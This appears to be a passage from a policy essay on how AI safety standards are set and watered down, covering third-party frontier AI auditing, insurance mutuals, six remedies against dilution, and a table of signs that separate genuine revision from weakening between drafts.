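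Government standards can be very slow to develop. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops that the think tanks CSET and CNAS held in 2022 to draw lessons for AI from banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. Speakers there said that the US workplace safety regulator can take 10 to 12 years to make a rule. The same regulator relies heavily on consensus bodies for the content of its standards, so the choice between public and private standards is less stark than either side suggests.

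The workshop's banking example suggests one way to divide the work between government and a standards committee. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, lets the most important banks choose how large a buffer they hold against bankruptcy, within a range the board sets. A legislature or regulator could likewise set the outer limits of acceptable AI risk and leave a committee to work out how to test for them. This would be harder for AI, because nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI disaster nearly as well as a bank can measure its buffer.

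*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on who checks compliance. It proposes that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information examine whole companies, including models that only employees use. A non-profit body would accredit and inspect the auditors. It would be patterned on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The government would have final approval of the body's standards, and a significant share of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

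Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, so auditors would often have only the company's own policy to audit against. They don't recommend a solution, but mention proposals for governments to set a risk level and for private institutions to find efficient ways to stay below it. Some contributors work for evaluators, a certification company or an AI insurer, which could gain business from the paper's auditing plan.

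Insurance could put a price on risk without a committee agreeing on a limit. In some industries, insurers have enforced safety codes, inspected their customers and paid for safety research, because they bear the losses. In others, they have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Insurance also makes a company less careful by covering part of its losses, so it reduces harm only when the insurer's pressure outweighs that effect.

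Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that harm outsiders. He recommends a narrow legal requirement that would lead a few major developers to insure against them through one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owns. Each member of a mutual would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a financial reason to demand stricter precautions from them. A voluntary club like the Frontier Model Forum lacks that financial incentive.

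Brundage and colleagues are more doubtful than Trout about insurance. They expect it to work mainly for ordinary operational risks, and less for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, which Trout cares most about. (Trout is one of their many co-authors, though the paper says that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.) They seem right about pricing, at least for now, since an insurer would need the same risk estimates that a standards committee lacks. A mutual could still help before it knew the correct price, by refusing cover to a company that wouldn't let inspectors in.

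### Six remedies

Legislators could set the aim and the minimum thresholds, which would take the most divisive questions away from the committee. Congress did this for dressers when it specified the weight of the child that a test must simulate. But a number in a statute can become outdated. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Mueller and Yoo, within months of the veto the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing, and commentators declared the threshold obsolete. A law could more safely specify the harms to prevent and the duty to stop when a model fails, and let a regulator update the numbers.

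If a regulator had the power to reject weak standards, firms could not get one accepted by threatening to leave or by shopping for a friendlier standards body. The European Commission used such a power when it refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management under the AI Act, though the dispute caused a delay of more than a year. The regulator also needs enough expertise to recognise a weak standard and enough political support to say so. That support can disappear quickly, as it did with the American table saw rule.

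Paying public-interest members to take part would help them cover the cost of attending for years. Mueller and Yoo support stipends, and Narayanan and colleagues recommend that professional organisations set up funds for access to standards. Ten full-time experts at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, which is trivial for the AI industry but a quarter of the budget of NIST's AI centre. If companies paid, someone else would have to choose the experts.

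Funding alone doesn't provide influence. The EU subsidises four organisations, but none of them has a vote. Votes may not be enough either. Mueller and Yoo describe a committee in which civil society holds 15 percent of the places. Even if most of those members objected, the other 85 percent could still declare a consensus. They suggest that committees could require consensus within each group of stakeholders. That would protect the minority but also give industry a veto, and deadlock usually suits those who are content with current practice. The rule would be safer if a regulator's own standard took effect whenever the committee failed to agree.

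If committees published comparisons of their drafts, outsiders could see what private bargaining had changed. The EU published its drafts of the code of practice, so anyone can tell that the disclosure rules loosened. Each comparison would take an editor a few weeks, and publishing it might make delegates less willing to compromise in public. Some test questions would have to stay secret, but a committee could still publish the limits, the exceptions and its reasons for each change. Publishing comparisons can't stop a bad change, but it helps the other remedies work better by showing people what to object to.

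Independent verification gives outsiders some of the information that only developers would otherwise have. It has strong precedents in American nuclear power and large banks, where examiners work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. But AI auditors are scarce, and an auditor who depends on a developer's fees may go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and developers. They also want auditors to register their questions and pass criteria before seeing any results. Even a perfect audit can only confirm that a company meets the standard, which may itself be weak.

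Frequent reviews would keep tests from becoming outdated. The 2022 workshop concluded from cybersecurity that standards need incremental updates as threats change, and some American developers already keep their standards open to amendment at any time. But every review is another chance to weaken the text, and the burden falls hardest on small groups. If a review takes two months of an expert's time, a charity would spend ten months over five years on yearly reviews, but only two on a five-year schedule. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals stable and let the practices change, which would limit what each review can reopen. The committee could also bar companies from claiming compliance when a test expires without a replacement, so that delay would hurt them instead of helping them.

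The power to reject a weak standard probably matters most. In the product safety cases, standards mostly got stricter when somebody outside the committee could impose an alternative, and stipends and published drafts have no comparable record. But a regulator that depends on the companies for its facts can't use that power well, so verification is almost as important.

### Signs of useful revision and of dilution

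A reader of a future draft can start by checking which existing models would fail the old text and which would fail the new one. If a model that failed before now passes, the committee should be able to point to evidence that the old test was wrong about it. If every model on the market passes both versions, the standard requires nothing new for now, whatever its wording. Outsiders will often lack the data for this comparison and will have to rely on the text and the published reasons.

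| Change between drafts | Suggests useful revision | Suggests dilution |
|---|---|---|
| A required method disappears | A result, a test and a limit replace it | A duty to take "appropriate" measures replaces it |
| A limit moves | The committee publishes new evidence about harm or measurement error | The only reason given is that current models would fail |
| The test changes | It comes closer to real attacks or real use | It becomes more predictable, or drops the hardest cases |
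| An exception appears | Someone other than the developer decides who qualifies | The developer decides for itself |
| A requirement moves to an optional list | The committee shows that it doesn't affect serious harm | It was the requirement that most developers failed |
| Public reporting shrinks | A regulator or auditor still receives the full report | Nobody outside the company receives it |
| A deadline slips | The text gives a new fixed date | The new date depends on work that the companies can delay |
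| The consequence of failing changes | The developer must still fix the fault or withhold the model | The developer only has to record its decision |

No single row settles the matter. Allowing one failure in 475 attempts instead of none in 300 looks like a concession but isn't one. Letting developers repeat a failed test until they pass is a serious concession, even though it leaves every limit unchanged.

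One way to judge a standard after publication is to check who has adopted it. If only companies that already complied sign up, the standard has changed little. It has more effect if it leads even one large developer to delay a release or add a safeguard, and incident reports and audits may eventually show whether that happened.
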